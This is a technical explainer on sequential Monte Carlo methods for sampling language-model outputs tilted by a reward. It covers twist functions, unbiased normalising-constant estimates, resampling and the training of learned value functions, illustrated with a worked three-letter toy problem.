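# Sequential Monte Carlo for Sampling Reward-Tilted Language-Model Outputs, and How Normalising-Constant Errors Accumulate

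## What does it mean to tilt a language model's outputs by a reward?

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one, appends it, and repeats until the text ends. Developers often want a particular kind of text, such as an answer that passes a checker or a reply that human raters would score highly. One way to specify this preference precisely is to leave the model unchanged and multiply the probability of each finished text by a score, so that good texts become more likely and bad ones less. The result is called the tilted distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), a family of algorithms from statistics that grows many partial texts side by side, is one of the main tools for drawing texts from it.

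### The target and its normalising constant

The original language model, called the base model, gives a finished text x probability p(x) in response to a fixed prompt. The text consists of T steps, each a single token or a longer block such as a sentence. A transformer outputs the probability of each next token explicitly, but when the steps are whole sentences, one can usually only draw samples, as Zhu and Lu (2026) point out in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*. Real texts vary in length, but theorists tend to fix T in advance, as Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*.

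The score is the terminal weight φ(x), a number that is never negative and that applies only to finished texts. The tilted distribution, or target, is

π*(x) = p(x) φ(x) / Z, with Z = Σ p(x) φ(x), summed over all texts x.

The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it equals the average terminal weight of a text drawn from the base model. Doubling φ everywhere also doubles Z, so the target depends only on the ratios between weights.

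Every prompt has its own Z, which is infeasible to compute exactly because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 steps, the sum has about 10^470 terms. The definition is still a convenient way to express a wide range of problems. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) list several sources for φ: a model of human preferences, a detector of bad behaviour (for testers looking for harmful outputs), or a verifier's prediction that a piece of reasoning is correct.

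### Exponentiated rewards

When the score comes from a reward r(x), the usual choice is φ(x) = exp(r(x)/β), with a temperature β > 0. If one text's reward is 1 higher than another's, at β = 0.5 the tilt multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by e², about 7.4. The exponential form follows from the objective that developers use when they train language models by reinforcement learning.

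Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, begin with what goes wrong under a simpler objective. Suppose one looks for the distribution q with the highest expected reward and nothing else. The best q puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or spreads it over several if they tie. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because the objective gives no credit for variety or for resemblance to ordinary language. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

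J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q‖p).

Here E_q denotes the average over texts x drawn from q, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]. The divergence is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise.

Finding the maximum takes two lines. By the choice of φ, the reward r(x) equals β log φ(x), so the objective is β times the average under q of log(p(x)φ(x)/q(x)). Now replace p(x)φ(x) by Z π*(x), which is just the definition of the target:

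J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖π*).

The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when q = π*. So the tilted distribution is the unique maximiser of penalised reward, and the maximum is β log Z. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity to translate between sampling accurately from π* and maximising J. A sampler with output distribution q falls short of the maximum by exactly β KL(q‖π*).

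Physicists know the exponential form as the Gibbs distribution, and control theorists (Kappen in 2005, Todorov in 2007) derived it for problems with a KL cost. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Their reading treats choosing the target and approximating it as separate steps, whereas reinforcement learning combines them. Training approximates the target by changing the network's parameters, while samplers such as SMC keep the parameters fixed and change the procedure for drawing texts.

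### Conditioning on success

For many tasks the score is either right or wrong, so φ(x) can be 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails, with no exponential. The target is then the base model conditioned on success, so failures have probability zero and successes keep their relative probabilities. Z is the base model's success rate, as Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) note in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*.

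As β shrinks toward 0, weighting outputs by the exponentiated 0/1 reward approaches conditioning on success. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, three correct ones with base probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones with 0.25 each. Conditioning on success gives the correct outputs probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Exponentiating the reward leaves some probability on the wrong outputs, but the correct ones hold about 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.2. At exactly β = 0, the penalty disappears and the objective no longer singles out the conditioned model, because every distribution over correct outputs earns the full reward, including one that produces the same correct answer every time.

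Rohatgi and colleagues use a toy problem of this kind that can be solved by hand but still shows most of the subject's difficulties. Each text is a string of T letters from the alphabet a, b, c, and the base model picks each letter uniformly at random. A string has weight 1 if it contains no c, and weight 0 otherwise. The target is then uniform over the 2^T strings of a's and b's, and Z = (2/3)^T.

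The obvious way to sample from a conditioned model is to draw whole texts and discard those that fail the condition. This is rejection sampling, and it extends to any weight φ with a known maximum φ_max. We draw x from the base model, keep it with probability φ(x)/φ_max, and otherwise draw again. Each attempt produces and keeps x with probability p(x)φ(x)/φ_max, which is proportional to π*(x), so the kept texts follow the target exactly. The method doesn't require knowing Z or scoring partial texts.

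Rejection sampling can take too many attempts to be practical. Each attempt succeeds with probability Z/φ_max, which is (2/3)^T for the three-letter problem. For T = 10 that is about 1.7%, or 58 attempts on average, which is manageable. For T = 100 it is about 2.5×10^-18, so at a million attempts per second, one success would take some 13,000 years on average. Real models have a milder version of this problem even for short outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, for a one-sentence story without the letter "e", and required 32 tokens with no early stop. Out of 10,000 samples, 6 met the constraint.

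### The exact value of a partial text

Rejection sampling wastes computation because it checks a string only once it is complete. A string that starts with c is already certain to be rejected, but the sampler still generates the other 99 letters. To avoid this waste, the sampler would need a score for unfinished texts.

The right score for a partial text s is the exact value V*(s), the expected terminal weight when the base model completes s. V* equals φ on a finished text, because nothing remains to average over, and Z on the empty text.

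With V* in hand one can sample from the target one step at a time. To see this, ask how likely a text from the target is to begin with s. Add up π* over all completions of s. The factor p(s) comes out of the sum, and what remains is the average terminal weight over the base model's completions, divided by Z. So the probability is p(s)V*(s)/Z. The same argument applies to su, the text s followed by a particular next step u, and gives p(s)p(u|s)V*(su)/Z. Dividing the second expression by the first leaves the target's probability of u given s:

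π*(u|s) = p(u|s) × V*(su) / V*(s).

The intractable parts of the whole distribution have either cancelled or moved into V*. The target multiplies the base model's probability of each step by the factor by which that step changes the expected outcome, so steps that improve the outcome become more likely and steps that worsen it become less likely. Zhao and colleagues call V* the optimal twist function because it twists the base model's next-step probabilities into the target's.

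A second quantity appears as soon as one has only an estimate of V*. Write V̂ for a learned value, a trained estimate that agrees with φ on finished texts. To draw the next step with probability proportional to p(u|s)V̂(su), one has to divide by

z(s) = Σ p(u|s) V̂(su), summed over the possible next steps u.

This is the one-step normalising constant of s, a local version of Z. It is the average learned value after one more step of the base model. When V̂ = V*, each V*(su) is the average terminal weight over all completions of su, so averaging over u gives the average over all completions of s. Hence z(s) = V*(s), and the divisor in the next-step rule is the value of the current text. This equality may not hold for a learned value.

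In the three-letter problem, a prefix of length t has value 0 if it contains a c. Otherwise the remaining T − t letters must all avoid c, so V* = (2/3)^(T−t). Appending an a to a prefix without a c raises the value to (2/3)^(T−t−1), a factor of 3/2, which turns the base probability of 1/3 into 1/2. The same holds for b, while c gets probability 0. The one-step constant is the sum of two terms, each 1/3 × (2/3)^(T−t−1), which equals (2/3)^(T−t), the value of the prefix. Sampling with the exact value therefore amounts to tossing a fair coin T times. For T = 100 this takes at most 300 value look-ups, whereas rejection sampling needs roughly 4×10^17 complete strings.

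The gap between those two figures comes from compounding. At each step the target raises the probability of a letter by a factor of only 1.5, which is easy to correct for at that step. Over a whole string the factors multiply to 1.5^100, about 4×10^17, and rejection sampling has to correct for the whole product at once. The toy problem is unusual in having a formula for V*. With a real language model, V* is an average over an astronomical number of continuations and is rarely available.

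### Measuring the distance from the target

A sampler that works with estimates usually draws from a distribution that differs from the target, and researchers measure the difference in three main ways. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For strings of one letter, the base model p gives a, b and c a third each, and the target π* gives them a half, a half and zero. The two differ most on the event "the letter is c", so the distance is 1/3. The KL divergence from target to base, used earlier as the penalty, is the average of log(π*/p) under π*, which is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The chi-squared divergence of π* from p is the average of (π*/p)² under p, minus 1, which is 0.5 here.

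Twice the square of the total variation distance is at most the KL divergence, which is at most the chi-squared divergence. The three differ greatly on long texts. At T = 100, the total variation distance between the base model and the target is almost 1, its maximum. The KL divergence, which grows in proportion to T, is about 41, and the chi-squared divergence is about 4×10^17. Bounding the chi-squared divergence is therefore a much stronger requirement than bounding the total variation distance.

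KL and chi-squared also depend on the order of their arguments. In the example, KL(π*‖p) is finite but KL(p‖π*) is infinite, because the base model gives some probability to strings that the target rules out. The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two candidate distributions. In Dymetman's five-output problem, one candidate is correct 93% of the time and is at total variation distance 0.07 from the conditioned model. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 0.88 of its probability on a single answer, and its distance is 0.54. When β is below about 0.06, the penalised reward J favours the second, because among imperfect candidates a small β makes the success rate count for far more than the spread of answers. π* itself still maximises J, consistent with the identity above.

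In the worst case, no method that scores only finished texts can improve on rejection sampling by more than logarithmic factors. Let C be the largest factor by which the target may raise the probability of any single text. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that such a method must score a number of texts at least proportional to C to come within total variation distance 1/4 of the target on every problem with this limit. Rejection sampling already matches that number up to logarithmic factors, so a faster general method needs information about partial texts.

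That information also has to be good. Zhu and Lu consider samplers that can draw next steps from the base model and look up a learned value for any partial text. The only guarantee is that this value changes by at most a factor of L > 1 from one step to the next. To come within distance 1/3 of the target on all such problems, a sampler still needs time of order at least L^(2T/3), which is exponential in the text length T.

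## How does sequential Monte Carlo sample from the tilted distribution?

Drawing each next step in proportion to p(u|s)V*(su), where V* is the exact value, yields a text from the target distribution, but replacing V* with a learned value V̂ generally changes the distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo uses weights to correct for the difference. It grew out of importance sampling, which weights only finished texts.

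### Weights that build up step by step

Importance sampling draws N whole texts from a distribution q that is easy to sample, called the proposal. Each text x gets the weight p(x)φ(x)/q(x), and the sampler outputs one of the N texts with probability proportional to its weight. The more q overproduces a text relative to the tilted distribution, the lower its weight. The mean weight also estimates Z, because its expected value is the sum of p(x)φ(x) over all texts. If the proposal is the base model, the weight is φ(x).

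Language models write texts one step at a time, and the weight can build up in the same way. Let q(u|s) be the probability that the proposal appends u to the partial text s, and give that step the weight

w = [p(u|s) / q(u|s)] × [V̂(su) / V̂(s)].

The weights of all T steps multiply to p(x)φ(x)/q(x) divided by V̂(∅), where ∅ is the empty text and V̂(∅) is therefore the same for every x. The first brackets multiply to p(x)/q(x). In the second brackets, each intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these values cancel and leave V̂(x)/V̂(∅), which equals φ(x)/V̂(∅) because V̂(x) = φ(x) at the last step.

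So the learned values of unfinished texts don't affect the total weight of a finished one. They only change how much of that weight is applied early. If V̂ is informative, a text heading for a low reward has a low weight long before it ends, and the sampler can stop extending it.

### The algorithm

SMC starts with N copies of the empty text, the particles. At each step it does the following:

1. Extend: for each particle s, draw a next step u from q(·|s) and append it.
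2. Weight: compute w from the formula above.
3. Resample: draw N particles with replacement from the current N, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Heavy particles tend to leave several copies and light ones tend to disappear. All N new particles then have equal weight.

After step T, the sampler draws one particle with probability proportional to its final weight and outputs its text, so it doesn't need another full resampling.

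The first two operations are importance sampling done step by step. Sequential Monte Carlo adds resampling, which moves computation from poor partial texts to promising ones.

For this to work, the proposal must give positive probability to every step that can lead to a text with positive terminal weight, and V̂ must be positive on every partial text that has such a completion. If V̂(s) = 0 for a partial text s with such completions, SMC drops s whenever it appears, and adding particles does not recover them. If all N weights are zero at once, the run fails and its estimate of Z is 0.

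### Twisting the intermediate targets

Each step of SMC aims at a distribution of its own. For texts of length t, the intermediate target is

π_t(s) = p(s) V̂(s) / Z_t,

where Z_t is the average of V̂ over texts of length t from the base model. The step weight is the unnormalised target of the new text, p(su)V̂(su), divided by that of the old text, p(s)V̂(s), and by q(u|s). In other words, it turns a sample suited to one intermediate target into a sample suited to the next. At length T, V̂ equals φ, so the last target is π*. The cancellation above leaves the earlier ones free.

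This freedom is easy to miss because the intermediate targets mattered for their own sake in the original uses of SMC. For example, an engineer tracking an aircraft wants to know where it is now, given the radar readings so far. For problems where only the final result matters, *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön, 2019) treats the intermediate targets as a design choice, useful only as far as they help with the final one.

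The three-letter problem of Rohatgi and colleagues, in which strings must avoid the letter c, shows how the choice of V̂ affects SMC. If V̂ = 1 for every unfinished string and the base model is the proposal, all the weights are 1 until the last step, so the scores come too late to help. If V̂ is instead 1 for strings without a c and 0 for the rest, SMC drops a string as soon as a c appears.

The exact value differs from this second choice only by the factor (2/3)^(T−t), which is the same for all strings of length t. Resampling compares particles of equal length, so the factor does not affect which ones remain. For the same reason, Zhao and colleagues define the best values only up to a constant for each length.

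Statisticians call this reshaping of the intermediate targets "twisting". Twisting multiplies the base model's distribution over partial texts by a function that predicts what comes later, and leaves the final target unchanged. Heng, Bishop and colleagues (2017), in *Controlled Sequential Monte Carlo*, stress that the twisted and untwisted sequences of distributions agree only at the final time.

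When V̂ equals the exact value, π_t is the distribution of the first t steps of a text from the target, which is the distribution the particles should follow. With a poor V̂, SMC may discard a promising opening at step 5 and spend the remaining steps on worse ones, since it never returns to a discarded opening. More particles make this less likely, so a poor twist needs a larger N.

### The estimate of Z, and why it is unbiased

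SMC also estimates the normalising constant. The estimate is

Ẑ = V̂(∅) × (mean weight at step 1) × … × (mean weight at step T).

Each mean weight estimates the ratio Z_t/Z_(t−1) of successive normalising constants, and V̂(∅) is Z_0, so the product estimates Z_T = Z. Researchers handle the first factor, V̂(∅), differently. Zhao and colleagues set Z_0 = 1, which removes it. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, start every particle with the weight of the empty string. Golowich and colleagues leave the factor out of their statement of the algorithm but begin their proof from it.

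The estimate Ẑ is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly Z, for any N, any V̂ and any proposal that meet the conditions above. Because the particles interact at every resampling, the mean weights at different steps are not independent, so one can't prove this by simply multiplying their expectations. Golowich and colleagues prove it by induction, using a slightly stronger claim.

Let Ẑ_t be V̂(∅) times the mean weights of the first t steps. For any function g of texts of length t, let A_t(g) be the weighted average of g over the particles just after the weighting at step t, with the weights scaled to add up to 1. The claim is that

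E[Ẑ_t A_t(g)] = E_p[V̂(s) g(s)],

where the left side averages over runs of SMC, and the right side averages over texts s of length t from the base model.

At t = 0 every particle is the empty text and Ẑ_0 = V̂(∅), so both sides equal V̂(∅)g(∅). Suppose the claim holds at t − 1. At step t, the new estimate is Ẑ_(t−1) times the mean weight, and A_t(g) has the sum of the weights in its denominator. That sum cancels, which leaves

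Ẑ_t A_t(g) = Ẑ_(t−1) × (the plain average of w × g over the N new particles).

Now hold everything up to the end of step t − 1 fixed. If a new particle descends from s, its expected w × g is the sum over u of q(u|s) times w times g(su). The proposal's probability q(u|s) cancels against the one in the weight, and the result is

h(s) = Σ p(u|s) V̂(su) g(su) / V̂(s).

Resampling picks each parent s in proportion to its weight, so the expected average over all new particles is A_(t−1)(h). Therefore E[Ẑ_t A_t(g)] = E[Ẑ_(t−1) A_(t−1)(h)]. By the induction hypothesis, applied to h, this equals E_p[V̂(s)h(s)]. The factor V̂(s) cancels, leaving the average of V̂(su)g(su) over texts of length t from the base model, which proves the claim at t.

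Setting t = T and g = 1 gives E[Ẑ] = E_p[φ] = Z. Setting g to 1 on a single text x and 0 elsewhere gives

E[Ẑ × (probability that the run outputs x)] = Z π*(x).

If Ẑ were the same in every run, it would equal Z and cancel, and the output would follow the target exactly. In practice Ẑ varies from run to run, so the output distribution differs from the target.

In the extreme case, N = 1 and the proposal is the base model. The single particle always has all the weight, so resampling changes nothing and the output is an ordinary text from the base model. Ẑ equals φ of that text, which has mean Z, consistent with the theorem. So an unbiased estimate of Z does not guarantee accurate samples. As N grows, Ẑ fluctuates less and the output's distribution approaches the target. Naesseth and colleagues quote a bound on the KL divergence between these two distributions that shrinks in proportion to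 1/N.

### Two proposals

The algorithm does not require a particular proposal. The simplest choice is the base model itself, which Zhu and Lu use for their main theorems. Then p/q = 1 and the weight is the ratio of values V̂(su)/V̂(s), so a particle gains weight if its latest step raised its value. This version needs only one new value per particle per step. It doesn't need the base model's probabilities, so it also works when the steps are whole sentences.

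The other main choice is the guided proposal, which draws u with probability p(u|s)V̂(su)/z(s). Substituting this into the weight formula cancels both p(u|s) and V̂(su), and leaves

w = z(s) / V̂(s).

The weight no longer depends on u, so all possible next steps of a given particle have the same weight, and no other proposal can make the weight vary less between draws. Zhao and colleagues call this the twist-induced proposal, and it is more widely known as the locally optimal proposal. Because z(s)/V̂(s) can be computed before the draw, SMC can also resample first and extend afterwards. Copies of the same particle then get separate draws for the next step instead of sharing one.

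The remaining variation comes from the Bellman error, the gap between z(s)/V̂(s) and 1. If V̂ = V*, the gap is zero, so every weight is 1, Ẑ = V̂(∅) = Z in every run, and even a single particle gives an exact sample.

#### One step by hand

In the three-letter problem with T = 3, the exact value is 8/27 for the empty string, 4/9 for "a" and "b", and 0 for "c". Suppose we use these values with N = 4, and the base model draws a, b, c, a. Each a or b has weight (4/9)/(8/27) = 3/2, so the four weights are 3/2, 3/2, 0 and 3/2, with mean 9/8. The running estimate of Z is then 8/27 × 9/8 = 1/3. The true Z is 8/27, about 0.296, so the estimate is 12.5% too high, because three of the four draws avoided c and the expected number is about 2.67.

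Other draws give other estimates:

| Draws without a c, out of 4 | Probability | Estimate of Z after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/81 | 0 |
| 1 | 8/81 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 24/81 | 2/9 |
| 3 | 32/81 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 16/81 | 4/9 |

No row is equal to 8/27, but the average over the rows is.

With the guided proposal, every particle starts with an a or a b. The one-step constant of the empty string equals that string's value, 8/27, so every weight is 1 and the estimate is 8/27 regardless of the draws.

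The first row of the table is a failed run, in which all four particles start with c. Each later step has the same 1/81 chance of failure, so with four particles about 71% of runs would fail before T = 100. With 20 particles, the chance of failure in 100 steps is about 3 in 100 million. A 20-particle run draws only 2,000 letters, so even with the plainer proposal, SMC gets most of the benefit of a good value function.

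#### What the guided proposal costs

Computing z(s) requires V̂ for every possible next step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, evaluating V̂ separately for each one would be far too slow. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by designing V̂ so that the sum over the vocabulary is tractable within a transformer.

φ may come from a separate reward model that scores one finished text at a time, so the sampler uses a learned approximation to φ in the last proposal. It then multiplies the last weight by φ(x) divided by the approximation, which keeps the final target exact. When each step is a sentence, there are too many possible sentences to sum over, so the sampler has to estimate z from a limited number of draws.

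#### Why the guided proposal still needs weights

The weights are still necessary even though the guided proposal already favours promising steps. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) show what goes wrong without them. They asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters.

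A common method, token masking, forbids each token that would immediately break the rule. This is the guided proposal for a V̂ that is 1 while the rule holds and 0 otherwise. Masking allowed the token "mortg" because its five letters were within the limit, but the text then had no natural continuation that stayed within it.

The missing weight would probably have prevented this. With this V̂, z(s) is the total probability the base model gives to the permitted next tokens. After "mortg" the model presumably puts nearly all its probability on completing "mortgage", so z(s) is tiny. At the next step SMC would give that particle a tiny weight and most likely drop it. Lew and colleagues describe such weights as a form of "hindsight", because the weights penalise a text for how hard it was to continue.

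Chan and colleagues measured a similar gap in a small experiment with GPT-2. They wanted completions that are probable under both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". One method multiplies the two probabilities of each whole string. The other multiplies them token by token and renormalises at every step, which amounts to guided sampling without weights.

The researchers scored 200 completions both as whole strings and token by token, then compared the scores with the completions' probabilities under an explicit prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-string scores had a correlation of 0.958 with those probabilities, and the token-by-token scores only 0.090. Token-by-token scoring favoured bland openings that suit any prompt, such as "a great guy."

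### Why resample, and what it costs

Without resampling, each particle's weight is a product of one factor per step, and after enough steps one particle usually has nearly all the total weight. The logarithm of the weight is a sum of one term per step, so the gaps between particles' log weights tend to widen as the texts grow. A gap of 10 in log weight is a factor of about 22,000 in weight. In a five-particle example by Naesseth and colleagues, one particle had almost all the weight after six steps.

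Statisticians call this weight degeneracy. The estimate depends on only one of the N texts. Adding particles helps slowly, because the number needed for importance sampling grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target to the proposal. For the three-letter problem at T = 100, with the base model as proposal, the exponential of this divergence equals the number of attempts needed for rejection sampling.

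Resampling changes this considerably. Naesseth and colleagues compared sampling with and without resampling, using 10 particles on a simple time-series model, and recorded the samples' average log-probability per step under the target, up to a constant. Without resampling, it fell from −2.76 at 10 steps to −9.86 at 40. With resampling, it fell only from −2.47 to −2.77.

#### Deciding when to resample

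Resampling adds noise of its own, because it replaces exact weights with random numbers of copies. As *Limit theorems for weighted samples with applications to Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* points out, it can only increase the variability of the estimate within a single step. It pays off later, when the next steps start from better texts. If the weights are nearly equal, there is little to gain, so many implementations resample only when the weights have become uneven. The usual gauge is the effective sample size,

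ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. The weights 3/2, 3/2, 0, 3/2 give 4.5²/6.75 = 3, which matches the number of particles with nonzero weight. A common rule is to resample when the ESS falls below N/2. Here N/2 is 2, so the sampler would not resample, and each particle would keep its weight. The string "c" would stay in the set with weight 0, and the model would use computation to extend it.

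When some steps skip resampling, one computes Ẑ by multiplying each particle's weights since the last resampling, averaging these products over the particles, and then multiplying the averages from all such stretches. The estimate remains unbiased. *Graphical model inference (2019)* shows this by treating a skipped step as resampling with equal probabilities under a scheme that keeps every particle exactly once, so the general proof covers it.

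A high ESS can be misleading, since it measures only how even the weights are. Just after resampling it is always N, even if all N particles are copies of one text. It can also be high when no particle is in a region where the target has high probability. A sudden drop, however, is a clear warning. Heng and colleagues ran a filter with 1,024 particles on 3,000 measurements of neural activity, and its ESS fell below 20% of N where the data changed abruptly, because the proposal did not use the new observations. The base model has the same weakness as a proposal, since it does not depend on φ.

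#### Lost diversity

Every resampling permanently removes some particles. In the worked example, the three usable strings are a, b and a, each with a third of the weight. Four independent draws all miss the b with probability (2/3)^4, about 20%. If they do, all the final strings of that run start with a, although half of the target's strings start with b.

Better resampling schemes reduce this accidental loss. If the normalised weights are laid end to end as segments from 0 to 1, each random point on the line copies the particle whose segment it lands in. Independent points can bunch together, so two common schemes spread the points more evenly. Stratified resampling draws one random point in each of N equal intervals, and systematic resampling shifts N evenly spaced points by a single random amount.

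With the particles in the order drawn, stratified resampling loses the b with probability 1/9. Systematic resampling never loses it, because the b's segment has length 1/3 and the points are only 1/4 apart. The unbiasedness proof holds for both schemes, since it uses only the expected number of copies of each particle. Naesseth and colleagues report that systematic resampling often does slightly better in practice, although for some orderings of the particles it can fail to converge.

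Lew and colleagues avoid duplicates altogether by drawing several continuations of each unfinished particle and selecting N of the candidates without replacement. Since many particles share an opening, their sampler also caches the transformer's computations for shared prefixes.

None of these schemes can stop the loss over a long run. Eventually all the final particles descend from a single early particle, which is called path degeneracy. For models of the tracking type, and under suitable conditions, the expected number of steps back to the common ancestor is at most of order N log N with N particles. Path degeneracy matters for text because the opening is part of the output, but it hardly matters when only the current state is needed, such as an aircraft's position.

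How much this matters depends on how many outputs one takes from each run. In the three-letter problem, swapping a and b at any position in all particles leaves the weights unchanged. By this symmetry, the single output of a successful run is exactly uniform over the permitted strings. But the N final strings of one run may all share their first 50 letters, so they are far from independent. Someone who needs independent samples has to run SMC separately for each one.

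### Where the method came from

Sequential importance sampling dates from 1969, and Rubin proposed resampling from weighted draws in 1987. In the early 1990s several groups, including Gordon and colleagues, combined the two into the particle filter, which tracks a hidden state, such as a position, from a stream of noisy measurements. The bootstrap filter of Gordon and colleagues moves each particle according to the model's dynamics and then weights it by how well it fits the new measurement. The counterpart for language models is SMC with the base model as the proposal.

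In 1999 Pitt and Shephard introduced the auxiliary particle filter, which uses the next measurement before moving the particles. Its "fully adapted" form corresponds to the guided proposal, but uses no measurements beyond the next one. Whiteley and Lee introduced twisted particle filters in 2014.

The next problem was to find good twists. In *The iterated auxiliary particle filter (2015)*, Guarniero, Johansen and Lee run the filter repeatedly, using the particles from each run to fit better twisting functions for the next. Heng and colleagues developed a related scheme, controlled SMC, from optimal control theory. They treat the twists as a policy that steers the particles, and refine that policy with each pass.

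According to *Online Rolling Controlled Sequential Monte Carlo (2025)*, both methods work only when one can sample from the twisted dynamics and compute the weights, typically with Gaussian dynamics and twists that are exponentials of quadratic functions. This restriction does not apply to language models that generate one token at a time, because a sum over a finite vocabulary replaces the integral.

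Lew and colleagues applied SMC to large language models in 2023, mainly for constraints that a program can check or score while the text is being generated. Many rewards apply only to a finished text, so in 2024 Zhao and colleagues trained neural networks to supply scores for partial texts.

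## Where do learned value functions come from, and how do they err?

The exact value V*(s) of a partial text s is rarely available, so developers train a network, V̂, to approximate it. Most training methods use one of three properties of V*. V*(s) is the average terminal weight of the completions of s, it equals the average of V* one step later, and it is proportional to how many times more often texts from the target begin with s than texts from the base model do. Each property leads to a different loss, which keeps a different kind of error small.

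### Regression on finished texts

The most direct method is to let the base model finish its texts and see how they score. Rohatgi and colleagues describe the usual recipe. Draw many texts x from the base model and compute φ(x) for each. Then, for every length t, fit V̂ to minimise the average of

(V̂(s) − φ(x))²,

where s is the first t steps of x. A single φ(x) is a noisy label for s, because another completion of s could have scored differently. But the number with the smallest expected squared distance from a random quantity is that quantity's mean. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best V̂(s) is therefore V*(s).

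Two earlier methods established this approach. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will have a desired property. Controlled decoding (Mudgal et al., 2023) minimises the squared error above. Zhao and colleagues stress that the partial texts can come from any source, but the base model must write the completions. If a stronger model wrote them, V̂ would estimate that model's success rate, and would be too high for openings that the base model can't complete successfully.

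Small changes to the training method can also shift the learned value. Fitting log V̂ to log φ, as Deng and Raffel did in 2023, estimates the average of log φ instead of the log of the average φ. If half the completions of s have weight 1 and half have weight 100, V*(s) is 50.5, but the best fit on the log scale gives V̂(s) = 10.

Zhao and colleagues point out a similar mismatch in controlled decoding, which trains V̂ to predict the expected reward but then draws each token in proportion to p(u|s) exp(V̂(su)/β). For the target with φ = exp(r/β), the correct factor is the average of exp(r/β), which can be much larger than the exponential of the average reward. More training data would not fix this. Suppose one opening always leads to reward 0.5, and another leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. At β = 0.1, exponentiating the average reward gives both openings a factor of about 148. The correct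 factor for the second is about 11,000, because the completions with reward 1 dominate the average.

Regression also works poorly when success is rare. In the three-letter problem, where strings must avoid the letter c, a million base-model strings of length 100 would almost certainly all contain a c, so every label would be 0 and V̂ = 0 would fit the data perfectly.

Even when some texts succeed, squared error measures absolute differences, while SMC depends on ratios. Valuing an opening at 0.01 when its true value is 0.001 overestimates it tenfold but adds less than 0.0001 to the loss. An overestimate of only 20%, from 0.5 to 0.6, adds 0.01, which is over a hundred times as much.

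### One-step consistency

When the value function is exact, the one-step constant z(s) equals the value of s. Conversely, if V̂ equals φ on finished texts and V̂(s) = z(s) on all unfinished ones, then V̂ = V*. This suggests penalising the gap directly:

(log z(s) − log V̂(s))² for unfinished texts, and (log φ(x) − log V̂(x))² for finished ones.

Reinforcement-learning researchers know this as a soft Q-learning loss, and Lioutas and colleagues used it for twisted SMC in 2022. Under the guided proposal, a particle's weight is z(s)/V̂(s), so the loss for unfinished texts is the squared logarithm of that weight. Training treats z(s) as fixed and moves V̂(s) towards it, so information about φ spreads backwards from the end of the text. The training texts can come from any source, since the loss doesn't use completions. The logarithm is undefined when φ = 0, but controlled decoding has a variant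 that compares z(s) and V̂(s) without logarithms.

The sum in z(s) runs over every possible next step. Path consistency learning, from Nachum and colleagues (2017), avoids the sum by using the SMC weight for a general proposal q:

(log V̂(su) − log V̂(s) − log[q(u|s)/p(u|s)])².

This needs only one next step u at a time. If V̂ = φ at the end, it is zero everywhere only when V̂ = V* and q is the target's next-step distribution, so the original method trains q along with the values.

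Sentence-length steps create another difficulty, because replacing z(s) with the value of one sampled next step adds the variance of that value to the squared error. Zhu and Lu suggest double sampling, a standard remedy that draws two next steps independently, subtracts V̂(s) from the value of each, and multiplies the two differences. The expected product is exactly (z(s) − V̂(s))².

According to Zhu and Lu, consistency losses control the local error from one step to the next, while regression on rollouts controls the global error between V̂ and V*. The distinction matters for long texts because small local errors can compound. If V̂(s) is 1% above z(s) at each of 100 steps, V̂ of the empty text is 1.01^100 ≈ 2.7 times its true value.

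### Learning from the target's own texts

A text from the target is V*(s)/Z times as likely to begin with s as a text from the base model. SIXO, which Lawson and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates this ratio by training a network to classify openings as coming from target texts or base-model texts, with equal numbers of each. The best possible classifier would give odds of V*(s)/Z that s came from the target. In the three-letter problem with T = 3, the letter a opens half of the target's strings and a third of the base model's, so the odds are 3/2. This equals the exact ratio, since V*(a) = 4/9 and Z = 8/27.

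Zhao and colleagues' own method, contrastive twist learning, matches distributions instead. Write π*_t for the distribution of the first t steps of a target text. The loss compares it with the intermediate target π_t at every length:

KL(π*_1‖π_1) + … + KL(π*_T‖π_T).

Only two parts of log π_t(s) depend on the network, log V̂(s) and the normalising constant, −log Z_t. The gradient of log Z_t is the average gradient of log V̂ under π_t. So each training update moves the parameters in the direction

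(average of ∇ log V̂(s) over π*_t) − (average of ∇ log V̂(s) over π_t),

summed over t. The positive term raises the value of openings that occur in target texts. The negative term lowers the value of openings that the current V̂ favours. The two terms cancel when the distributions match.

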